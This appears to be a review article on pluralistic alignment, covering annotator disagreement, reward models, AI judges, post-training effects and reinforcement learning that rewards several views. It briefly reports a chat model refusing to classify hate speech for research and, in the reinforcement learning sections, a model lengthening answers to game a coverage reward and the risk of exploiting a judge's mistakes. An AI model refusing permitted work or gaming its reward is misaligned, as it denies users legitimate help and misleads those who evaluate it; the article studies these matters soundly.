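The best model on each dataset had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than ordinary reward models. The new mean-and-variance model also predicted which response an annotator would prefer as accurately as the ordinary models did. But part of the gain comes from the ordinary models doing slightly worse than chance, and even with an AUROC of 0.648, the model ranks a pair that divided annotators below one they agreed on about 35% of the time. A developer could use it to select pairs for people to check, but it would miss too many divided pairs to replace those people.

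### AI judges and divided pairs

Many benchmarks now use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the same pairs, using a prompt from a widely used benchmark that lets the judge declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 74% of pairs where they were divided, and 43% of pairs they considered ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 65%, 57% and 52%.

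When annotators disagreed about whether a system should comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge also favoured the complying response, which won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses were refusals, the judge usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that didn't, and a flat statement of inability usually lost. A developer who keeps the model version with the best benchmark score will therefore favour one policy on refusals, although people disagree about which policy is right.

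In another test, the judge scored responses to unclear requests. It gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. This is slight evidence that AI judges don't always push models towards a single answer. However, covering several meanings of an unclear request is easier than being fair to several views of a clear question.

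Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark, and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. In all 21, the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response. Removing such prompts would stop the benchmark from penalising cautious models, but it would also leave disputed requests untested. Scoring the prompts as ties, or testing them separately, would avoid both problems.

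### Several acceptable responses

When annotators have to choose one of two responses, the data always contains a winner, even if they would have accepted both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed this constraint in *Hidden Consensus*, a study of 20 Malaysian participants. They wrote prompts on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, such as religion, language and privacy, and collected three AI responses to each. For each prompt, three participants judged whether each response was acceptable, and could accept any number of them.

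On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues argue that a rule that keeps only the most accepted response can discard valid cultural and historical points of view. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

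The 79% figure doesn't show this on its own, as a calculation that is not in the paper makes clear. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 64.9%. Suppose that every acceptance was an independent event with that probability, so that neither the response nor the participant's background made any difference. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given response would be

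3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ ≈ 0.717

and the chance that at least two of the three responses get that much support would be

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ ≈ 0.805

That is about 86 prompts out of 107, when the study found 85. The same assumption comes close to several of the study's other results:

| Result | Observed | Expected if acceptances were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 85 of 107 | 86 |
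| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 23 of 107 | 20 |
| Prompts with a tie for the most accepted response | 44 of 107 | 49 |
| Times a participant accepted two or three responses to a prompt | 225 of 321 | 230 |

Chua and colleagues also report that choosing one winner per prompt makes response A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14, although B received the most acceptances overall. Ties could explain most of A's lead. If the three responses were equally popular and every tie went to the earliest letter, the expected wins would be about 56 for A, 31 for B and 19 for C.

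The researchers considered whether some participants were accepting responses indiscriminately. They found no significant correlation between how many responses a participant accepted and how often those responses had majority support. Independent acceptances would produce no correlation either, so this check doesn't rule them out.

Participants had to give a reason for each judgment, and some of those reasons describe distinct considerations, which suggests that they weren't answering at random. For example, participants accepted a response about the use of Malay in private companies because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms. A single-winner rule would discard that response. Still, two accepted responses to the same prompt may express much the same view. The researchers asked the models for one response that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was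 balanced, but on sensitive prompts the models often gave similar, hedged answers. It would be better evidence of distinct cultural points of view if people who share a background tended to accept the same responses, but establishing that would take many more than 20 participants.

The study shows that a response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable to most people. A Bradley-Terry reward model can preserve some of this information by giving the two responses similar scores. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they could not test how much of this information one would preserve.

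### Whose preferences, and between what

The best-known attempt to widen the annotator pool is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who compared responses from 21 language models in conversations that were often about values. The data shows that people want different things from a chatbot, but it can't show how a group would divide over the same pair of responses, because only the participant who wrote each prompt judged the responses to it.

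A diverse pool also has little effect if the responses are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a person who mentions a loss. Some people would like a chatbot to affirm their faith and others would prefer secular comfort, but a dataset of only secular responses can't record the difference.

Researchers classified models' responses on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. When models produced four independent responses to an everyday request, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time. When the researchers instead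 asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

The team then tested whether this limits what models can learn from PRISM. They kept PRISM's prompts and compared two sets of responses, the original ones from 21 models and a varied set from one model. An AI judge simulated an annotator who always prefers a given value, for example by choosing the more traditional response. The team fine-tuned language models on those choices and measured how often the judge preferred the models' new responses to the ones they gave before fine-tuning. That rate was little better than chance with PRISM's own responses and about 70–90% with the varied set.

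This is good evidence that the choice of responses matters, since the prompts and the judge stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about people, who are less consistent than the simulated annotator. The judge also made mistakes. It matched human labels on about 86% of test pairs for the first scale and 78% for the second.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see roughly how opinion divides on the same choice.

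### Training on different groups and different rules

Community Alignment shows how to collect more varied preferences, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer trains on one group's preferences instead of another's. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated AI responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men tended to rate the same responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants tended to find them more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants tended to find them more emotionally aware than White participants did.

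The researchers fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal and White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings. The differences were small, around 3 to 5 percentage points.

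GPT-4o-mini scored all of these responses, so the study measured every group's model against one standard. The model trained on Black participants' ratings was less emotionally aware according to GPT-4o-mini, but Black participants might have disagreed. Participants within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for their toxicity ratings, so a model trained on one group's ratings still combines conflicting opinions.

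Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity compared with the model before fine-tuning.

| Training labels | Reduction in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

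Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging did almost as well, even though it produces a single label for each item. The advantage over majority vote may therefore come from using how strongly people felt, not from preserving their disagreement. If two people rate a response 3 for toxicity and one rates it 5, the majority label is 3 but the average rounds to 4.

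The amount of training data may matter too. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 distinct items, and raters differed by at least one point on about 85% of them. Keeping only the items on which raters fully agreed therefore discards most of the data, which could explain that method's poor result even if losing minority views had no effect.

The study also measured success by a goal that most people share, making chatbots less toxic. A method that reduces toxicity could still leave a model one-sided on abortion or taxation, where people disagree about the goal itself.

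## Comparing language models before and after training on single answers

A base model is a language model that has completed only pretraining. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which can combine supervised examples, RLHF and RLVR. If single answer keys make models one-sided, a model's answers to contested questions should differ before and after post-training. Several teams have made this comparison, but post-training changes many things at once, including the length of the model's responses and whether it answers at all.

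### Survey answers

Sorensen and colleagues included a small experiment of this kind in their roadmap for pluralistic alignment. They gave multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, and a 120-question personality test, to base models and their post-trained versions. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's, averaged over five prompts. These are the distances from American survey respondents:

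| Base model | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.41 (Alpaca), 0.52 (Tulu) |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26. The base models' answers were already further than that from Americans' answers, and post-training widened the gap. The same happened with Japanese and German respondents. The only exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that the two versions they tested were a before-and-after pair.

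Alpaca and Tulu are both post-trained versions of LLaMA, yet the distance rose by 0.03 for one and 0.14 for the other. The size of the effect evidently depends on how developers post-train the model. The post-trained models' answers were also less spread out than the base models'. But because the questions were multiple-choice, the experiment measured only concentration across samples.

### Adapting to a particular person

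A model with a strong default answer might still be useful to people who disagree with it, if it adapts when the prompt contains evidence of their views. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this ability, which they call in-context steerability, in *Spectrum Tuning*. In one task, the model is given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and has to predict that person's next answer.

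Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. It significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches.

When the team ran the same test on eight standard sets of questions with correct answers, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the tuned models had not simply become worse at using examples in a prompt.

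Accuracy also understates the change. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly after instruction tuning, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average cross-entropy loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 22%, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. The instruction-tuned model gave far too little probability to answers other than its top choice.

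The team also compared the models' answers with target distributions on seven datasets, most of which recorded how groups of people had answered. Instruction tuning moved the answers further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about random draws. The scores somewhat overstate how well the base models did, because they consider only valid answers, and the base models assigned those only about half of the total probability.

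Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the loss of steerability. Instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, developers may train too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, or they may overfit to particular benchmarks. Only the second directly concerns the answer key, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate it from the other two.

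### Several views in one response

A model's responses can become more alike because each one covers more views. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training. Their main dataset has 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. They drew five responses to each question from Llama 2 and five from Llama 2 Chat, its post-trained version.

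The post-trained model, Llama 2 Chat, gave more similar responses to the same question than the base model did. The average word overlap between two responses rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when GPT-4 classified each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", most of the base model's responses were "yes" or "no", while Llama 2 Chat presented both sides much more often. Llama 2 Chat also took the same position more consistently. Model A in the earlier example likewise sets out the cases for and against a car ban in much the same words every time.

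Lake and colleagues then checked whether the lost content was useful. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model response was and how much of its content the Llama 2 Chat response covered. Base-model responses with a lot of content that the chat response didn't cover were mostly unhelpful, which suggests that some of the lost diversity was irrelevant text. However, GPT-4 is also post-trained, so it may underrate the kinds of response that post-training makes rarer.

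The change in "both" responses may come largely from longer answers. On the controversial questions, the base model's responses averaged 37 words, which leaves little room for a second view, while Llama 2 Chat's averaged 412. Readers still benefit from seeing both sides. But a "both" label doesn't show that a response treats the sides fairly, and on the Noah's Ark question, presenting them as equally plausible would be false balance.

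The team also made the base model behave more like a chatbot by putting general instructions and three example conversations in the prompt. The average response grew to 203 words, word overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.23, and the model's position on each question became more consistent. Some concentration can therefore come from showing a model what sort of response to write, without changing its weights.

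With more help, the base model could imitate Llama 2 Chat closely. The most effective prompts included a summary of Llama 2 Chat's response to the question. With these prompts, the closest of five base-model responses had a word overlap of 0.33 with Llama 2 Chat's response on the 50 open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between two Llama 2 Chat responses. The summary gives away much of the content, so this result shows that the base model can write such responses, but not that it would do so without this help.

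Lake and colleagues tested only open models with about 7 billion parameters, and they warn that larger models may behave differently. Still, their results suggest that a narrower range of responses doesn't prove a model is one-sided. Training on human preferences can produce a model that often presents both sides, as Llama 2 Chat does after RLHF.

### Reasoning models and divided annotators

RLVR offers a more direct test of training on single answers. Developers use it to train reasoning models, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. These models write out their working at length before they answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models are worse at predicting how people will disagree.

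They gave models the original annotation guidelines and asked what percentage of annotators would answer yes. One of the five datasets covers hate speech, three cover positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, and one covers preferences between chatbot responses. They compared a model from the DeepSeek-R1 series with what they classed as an RLHF model from the same base, at each of five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

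Ni and colleagues used two main measures, variance correlation and distributional alignment. If a share p of annotators answers yes, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Variance correlation is the correlation between this variance and the variance calculated from the model's predictions. It is high when the model predicts more disagreement on the items that divide people more. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so lower values are better.

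Suppose people judge three posts, and two models predict the share who will call each one hateful:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Variance correlation | Average gap, all posts | Average gap, posts 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0% | 40% | 50% | | | |
| Model X | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0.91 | 20 points | 30 points |
| Model Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined | 20 points | 5 points |

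Model X identifies which posts divide people but underestimates how much. Model Y gives the same answer whatever the post contains, yet it does much better on the two posts that divided people.

The team tested the models on 1,000 randomly chosen items from each dataset and on 200 where at least a third of annotators, and at least two people, disagreed with the majority. Five sizes, five datasets and prompts with or without examples gave 50 comparisons:

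| Test | Share of comparisons in which the R1-series model did better |
| --- | --- |
| Random items, variance correlation | 40% (not statistically significant) |
| Random items, distributional alignment | 62% |
| Random items, predicting the majority label | 36% |
| Divided items, distributional alignment | 18% |

Written reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Telling the RLHF models to reason step by step improved their predictions on divided items in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the R1-series models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues suggest that training a model on answers a program can verify may weaken its ability to represent several debatable answers.

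How the researchers ask the question also matters. They asked each model ten times for the label annotators were most likely to give, and treated the frequency of each answer as the model's prediction of how annotators split. On divided items, this did worse than asking for a percentage in 98% of comparisons, partly because a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split should name the majority label all ten times. Under this method, the R1-series models were better than the RLHF models at predicting the majority label.

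### Whether RLVR caused the difference

The result on divided items is weaker evidence against RLVR than the 18% figure suggests, partly because cautious predictions score well on the test. The minority always included at least a third of annotators, so a model that predicted 50% every time would never be more than 17 points off. The R1-series models were off by an average of 22 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and prompt, and the RLHF models with step-by-step reasoning were off by 19 to 28.

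ModernBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on human labels, shows how misleading the test can be. On chatbot preferences, its variance correlation was 0.003, so it essentially could not identify which items divided people. Yet its average gap on the divided items was 9 points, compared with 18 for the best prompted model.

The R1-series models may therefore have scored worse mainly because they made more confident predictions. This would also explain why they did better on random items, where people agree more often. The variance correlations, which constant hedging does not improve as easily, didn't differ significantly.

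The headline comparison also gave the RLHF models an advantage. In a recount from the paper's full results, the R1-series models win 9 of 50 comparisons (18%) when each is compared with the better of its counterpart's two scores, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They win 11 of 50 against the step-by-step scores alone, and about half against the scores without step-by-step reasoning.

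The most serious problem is that most of the models labelled RLVR had not gone through it. DeepSeek made the four smaller R1 models by distillation, which in this case means fine-tuning existing models on examples written by R1. Only the full-size R1 had been trained with reinforcement learning. The recount separates it from the others:

| R1-series model | Wins on divided items against the better RLHF score |
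| --- | --- |
| Full-size DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 10 |
| Four distilled models | 4 of 40 |

DeepSeek-R1's average gap over its ten tests was 22.7 points. Its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 23.8 points with step-by-step reasoning and 23.6 without. The one pair that includes an RLVR-trained reasoning model therefore shows no overall disadvantage for that model. Even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning.

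The 8-billion-parameter pair is even harder to interpret, because only the model labelled RLHF, not the one labelled RLVR, had gone through RLVR. The team used Tülu 3.1 as the RLHF model because Meta's own chat model refused to classify hate speech. But the Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu, used RLVR in the last stage of the model's training.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show why it matters to separate the stages of training. They counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered, and their comparison includes some of the same Qwen models:

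| Size | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | Distilled from R1 | Trained with reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Nearly all of the increase in the models' tendency to answer was already present in the distilled models, which had learned by imitating examples, so comparing only the first and last columns could lead a reader to credit it to reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues say that drawbacks of this kind arise from RLHF and supervised training on reasoning as well as from RLVR.

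A change in how often models answer can also distort a survey comparison. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 contested questions before training and all 100 afterward. Its answers could look more or less one-sided simply because they now cover the 50 questions it used to decline. Tu and colleagues also warn that researchers often give RLVR models more attempts at each problem than the models they compare them with, and that some models have seen the test questions during training.

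Ni and colleagues' explanation for the difference depends on 40 hate-speech items, which they picked because R1 and V3 made very different predictions. In 85% of these items, R1's reasoning relied on the written guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's reasoning considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, but V3 reasoned that people on the left might find a post about them offensive.

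This resembles the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling, with R1 applying the rule and V3 predicting people's reactions. It is a plausible account of how training on mathematics could affect judgments about hate speech. But the sample was chosen for extreme differences, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and the same two models performed about equally well on divided items.

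Predicting more disagreement doesn't always reflect a better understanding of people. RLHF models tended to give higher hate-speech scores to posts with exclamation marks or words in capitals. For the post "DEFEND EUROPA", an RLHF model predicted that 60% of annotators would call it hateful and an R1-series model predicted 30%, but no annotator called it hateful.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and developers have since changed their models and training methods. The results are a reason to test current reasoning models, but they don't establish how those models handle disagreement.

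### Training on varied answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also developed the method that *Spectrum Tuning* is named after, a form of post-training meant to preserve variety. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many consist of one person's opinions or ratings, and others include poems of a particular type or numbers drawn at random from a distribution.

A training text usually starts with a description of a task, followed by several examples in random order. For a survey, an example is a question and one person's answer. Training rewards the model for predicting the answers, but not the description or the questions. One text in five has no description, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

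Because the method minimises cross-entropy, the model learns to match the population's split on the first question of a survey, when it has no information about the respondent. It also learns to adapt its predictions as it is given more of that person's answers. Training makes only one pass through the data, so the model is less likely to memorise particular people's answers.

The team trained the three base models and tested them on tasks from sources it had kept out of training. To find out whether the type of data mattered, it also trained one set of models in the same way on 3,900 texts about tasks that test knowledge or ability, and another on 3,900 texts from its own collection. The table gives averages across the three model families. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the square of the distance used earlier, so lower values mean a closer match to the target distribution. The last column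 gives the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts at tasks with many valid answers, with only a description in the prompt.

| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Distinct valid outputs per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, 38,800 texts | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, 3,900 texts | 0.086 | 21.8 |
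| Same method, 3,900 knowledge and ability texts | 0.111 | 12.7 |

Base models produced few usable outputs because they often did not do the task. Instruction-tuned models usually did the task but repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct valid outputs than either and matched the target distributions more closely on average. On individual tests of distributional alignment, it did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in 1.

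Spectrum Tuning also worked on instruction-tuned models. Their average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when the team started from base models. Further training can largely reverse the effect of instruction tuning on a model's spread of answers.

The method doesn't produce a finished chatbot. Its models performed about as well as their base models on standard tests of ability, and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. They also often ignored precise requests, such as to answer "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues say that giving the single best chat response and representing a spread of answers may be fundamentally in tension.

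### Isolating the answer key

The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of training on single answers, because the starting models, method and number of texts were the same and only the type of data differed. Training on knowledge and ability tasks raised the average divergence from 0.083 in the base model to 0.111, while training on varied answers left it almost unchanged at 0.086. The developers' instruction tuning raised it to 0.228, an increase about five times as large as the one from knowledge and ability tasks. These results suggest that the type of data matters, but they don't show how much of instruction tuning's effect comes from the answer key, since instruction tuning uses far more data.

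The two sets of texts also differed in subject, however, and not only in whether they contained one answer or several. A cleaner experiment would start with several copies of one base model and a set of contested questions that many people had answered. Researchers would give every copy the same amount of training, using the same algorithm, and vary only these features:

| Copy | Training questions | Answers used in training |
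| --- | --- | --- |
| All labels | Contested | Every annotator's answer |
| Majority label | The same contested questions | The most common answer, repeated |
| Balanced response | The same contested questions | One written response that explains the main views |
| Mathematics | Mathematics problems | The correct answer |

The researchers would then test every copy and the untrained base model on new contested questions. They would ask each question many times to measure how concentrated the answers are, and collect long responses to measure how one-sided they are. They would also need to repeat the experiment with reinforcement learning, because the most popular answer has the highest expected reward even when developers keep every label.

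Comparing the all-labels and majority-label copies would measure the effect of discarding minority answers. The mathematics copy would test the separate idea behind Ni and colleagues' explanation, that learning single answers to settled questions makes a model too certain about contested ones. Most RLVR training uses settled questions with single answers, so it could harm a model even if every entry in the answer key were correct.

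The balanced-response copy would test whether the problem is having only one answer or the content of that answer. If training made its responses nearly identical but they still explained the main views, developers could avoid one-sided responses by writing better keys.

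## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward more than one answer

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moral dilemmas and found that an algorithm that simply maximises reward scored highest. They had expected rewarding several answers to reduce any one-sidedness caused by training on one. They conclude that RLVR can teach moral reasoning without a special mechanism for preserving diversity, but whether that follows depends on what the reward measured.

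### A rubric for moral dilemmas

The dilemmas come from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent has to decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list. The criteria have weights from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant moral considerations, and the rest cover clarity, logic, helpfulness and avoiding harm.

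Zhang and colleagues turned these rubrics into a reward:

reward = (weight of good criteria met / total weight of good criteria) − (weight of bad criteria met / total weight of bad criteria)

Suppose the good criteria for a dilemma have a total weight of 10 and the bad ones a total weight of 4. A response that meets good criteria worth 8 and a bad one worth 1 earns 8/10 − 1/4 = 0.55. An average rubric has 23 criteria, and only about two are bad, so meeting one bad criterion can lower the score as much as missing half of the good ones. MoReBench's own formula pools all the weights, which makes each bad criterion matter less.

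The rubrics don't favour a particular conclusion. Chiu and colleagues had experts write careful arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. A rubric is therefore much less restrictive than an answer key that accepts only "B". It is still a single target, because it measures every response against the same list of considerations. A model that gave the same excellent response to a dilemma every time would get the highest possible score.

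### DAPO and FlowRL

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with five algorithms, four of which maximise expected reward. One of the four, GRPO, generates a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DAPO refines GRPO mainly by skipping prompts on which every response earned the same score and by loosening the limit on how much a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely word.

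The fifth algorithm, FlowRL, trains the model toward a distribution in which each response's probability is proportional to exp(β × reward). If β is 10, the target makes a response that scores 0.7 about 2.7 times as likely as one that scores 0.6. A larger β concentrates this distribution more on high-reward responses, the reverse of its effect in the KL penalty.

| Algorithm | Qwen, public set | Llama, public set | Qwen, theory set | Llama, theory set |
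| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO came first in every column, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four and REINFORCE++ in three, so the evidence for maximising reward comes mostly from DAPO. The experiment also compares two packages of techniques that both include something to preserve variety. DAPO loosens the limit on unlikely words, partly to stop the model's outputs from becoming repetitive. FlowRL's target, as Zhang and colleagues write it, is also the best solution for an algorithm that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

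### High scores without variety

The table gives the average score of a single response. Zhang and colleagues also report the average over eight responses, which has the same expected value. They treat FlowRL's failure to do better on that measure as evidence that its diversity brings no benefit, but eight responses that each score 0.6 have the same average whether they are identical or defend different positions. FlowRL also deliberately gives some probability to lower-scoring responses, which reduces its average even when it works as intended.

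The researchers explain their result by arguing that good moral responses resemble one another more than good mathematical ones do. They used a language model to represent the meaning of 500 high-scoring responses per question as numbers, and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases they present, the mathematical responses formed several clusters, while the moral responses mostly formed one. The rubric alone could produce this pattern. Responses to a dilemma have to mention the same considerations to score highly, so their texts will be similar even if their conclusions differ. Mathematical responses are usually scored only on the final answer, so their methods can differ.

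One example does directly show responses concentrating on one opinion. In it, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a badly made dress. Zhang and colleagues compared two responses from each of three models, trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. All six responses listed the advantages and drawbacks of each option, then recommended the same compromise of an honest but constructive review and a private conversation with the brand. FlowRL didn't prevent this, perhaps because its target covers whole responses, so a model can spread its probability over many wordings of one opinion.

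The scores are also uncertain. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as a judge throughout training, so the team trained a much smaller model on GPT-5's judgments. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the public set but only 69% of the theory set, which asks models to reason within a named ethical theory. A model trained against such a judge can learn to exploit its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't state which judge produced the final scores, or whether they kept the test dilemmas out of training. Their list of theories also includes care ethics and justice as fairness, while Chiu and colleagues list two theories that base morality on agreement between people.

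Length is another possible explanation for the gains. Chiu and colleagues warn that longer texts have more opportunities to meet criteria. They therefore report a length-corrected score, but the training reward had no such correction.

The study is reasonable evidence that developers can raise rubric scores without FlowRL. It can't show that pluralistic alignment is possible without diversity, because the reward didn't measure how many of the views people hold appeared in a response or across a set of responses.

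### Rewarding coverage of several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) built a reward that counts views. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations with relevant perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure each situation they used had at least five perspectives.

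A response in their format lists several perspectives and then summarises them. A small model measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference perspective, and a matching procedure pairs them one to one, so one vague sentence can't earn credit for several references. Most of the reward is for coverage, the share of references that the response matches. A smaller part is for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that remains after merging near-duplicates, and correct formatting earns a small bonus. If a response lists four perspectives, two of them nearly identical, and matches three of five references, its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4.

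The team first fine-tuned models on 16,000 example responses from a larger model, then trained them with GRPO on 12,000 situations. It compared the trained models with models without this training that were explicitly asked for several perspectives. The score on the team's own test set is the average probability, as a percentage, that a separate inference model gives to the response expressing a reference perspective. Another language model judges coverage on OP-Bench, an outside benchmark of social and political questions.

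| Model | Team's test set | OP-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved both small models on both tests. They overtook GPT-5.4 only on the team's own test set, so some of their gain there probably comes from learning how ValuePrism phrases and divides up perspectives. The results also depend heavily on accurate matching. On situations with five reference perspectives, Qwen2.5-3B scored 33.2 with prompting alone and 54.6 after the full training, but only 30.1 when the team used an untuned similarity model and simpler matching.

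A reward for coverage encourages long answers. Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model gaming the reward. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the score on those situations from 54.6 to 43.7. The chosen ratio of 5 to 1 avoided both problems.

The most important limitation is the list of reference perspectives, which determines what counts as a reasonable view. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups. Coverage also gives every reference equal credit, however many people hold that view.

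GRPO maximises reward, and here it produced responses with more views. This supports a narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, that what the reward measures may matter more than whether the algorithm seeks diversity for getting several views into one response. A model trained this way could still give the same list of views every time.

### Training several reward models

Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate language model on each reward model in their weighted set. These models could produce different answers without any one model having to balance them. A developer could show users all the answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request.

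The first reward model learns from the shares of annotators who preferred each response. Each later model learns from the remaining errors. After adding each one, the procedure adjusts how much weight every model gets. If 60% of annotators prefer A, a single reward model that always picks A has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Three equally weighted models, two of which pick A, predict that 67% prefer A, which reduces the error to about 0.004.

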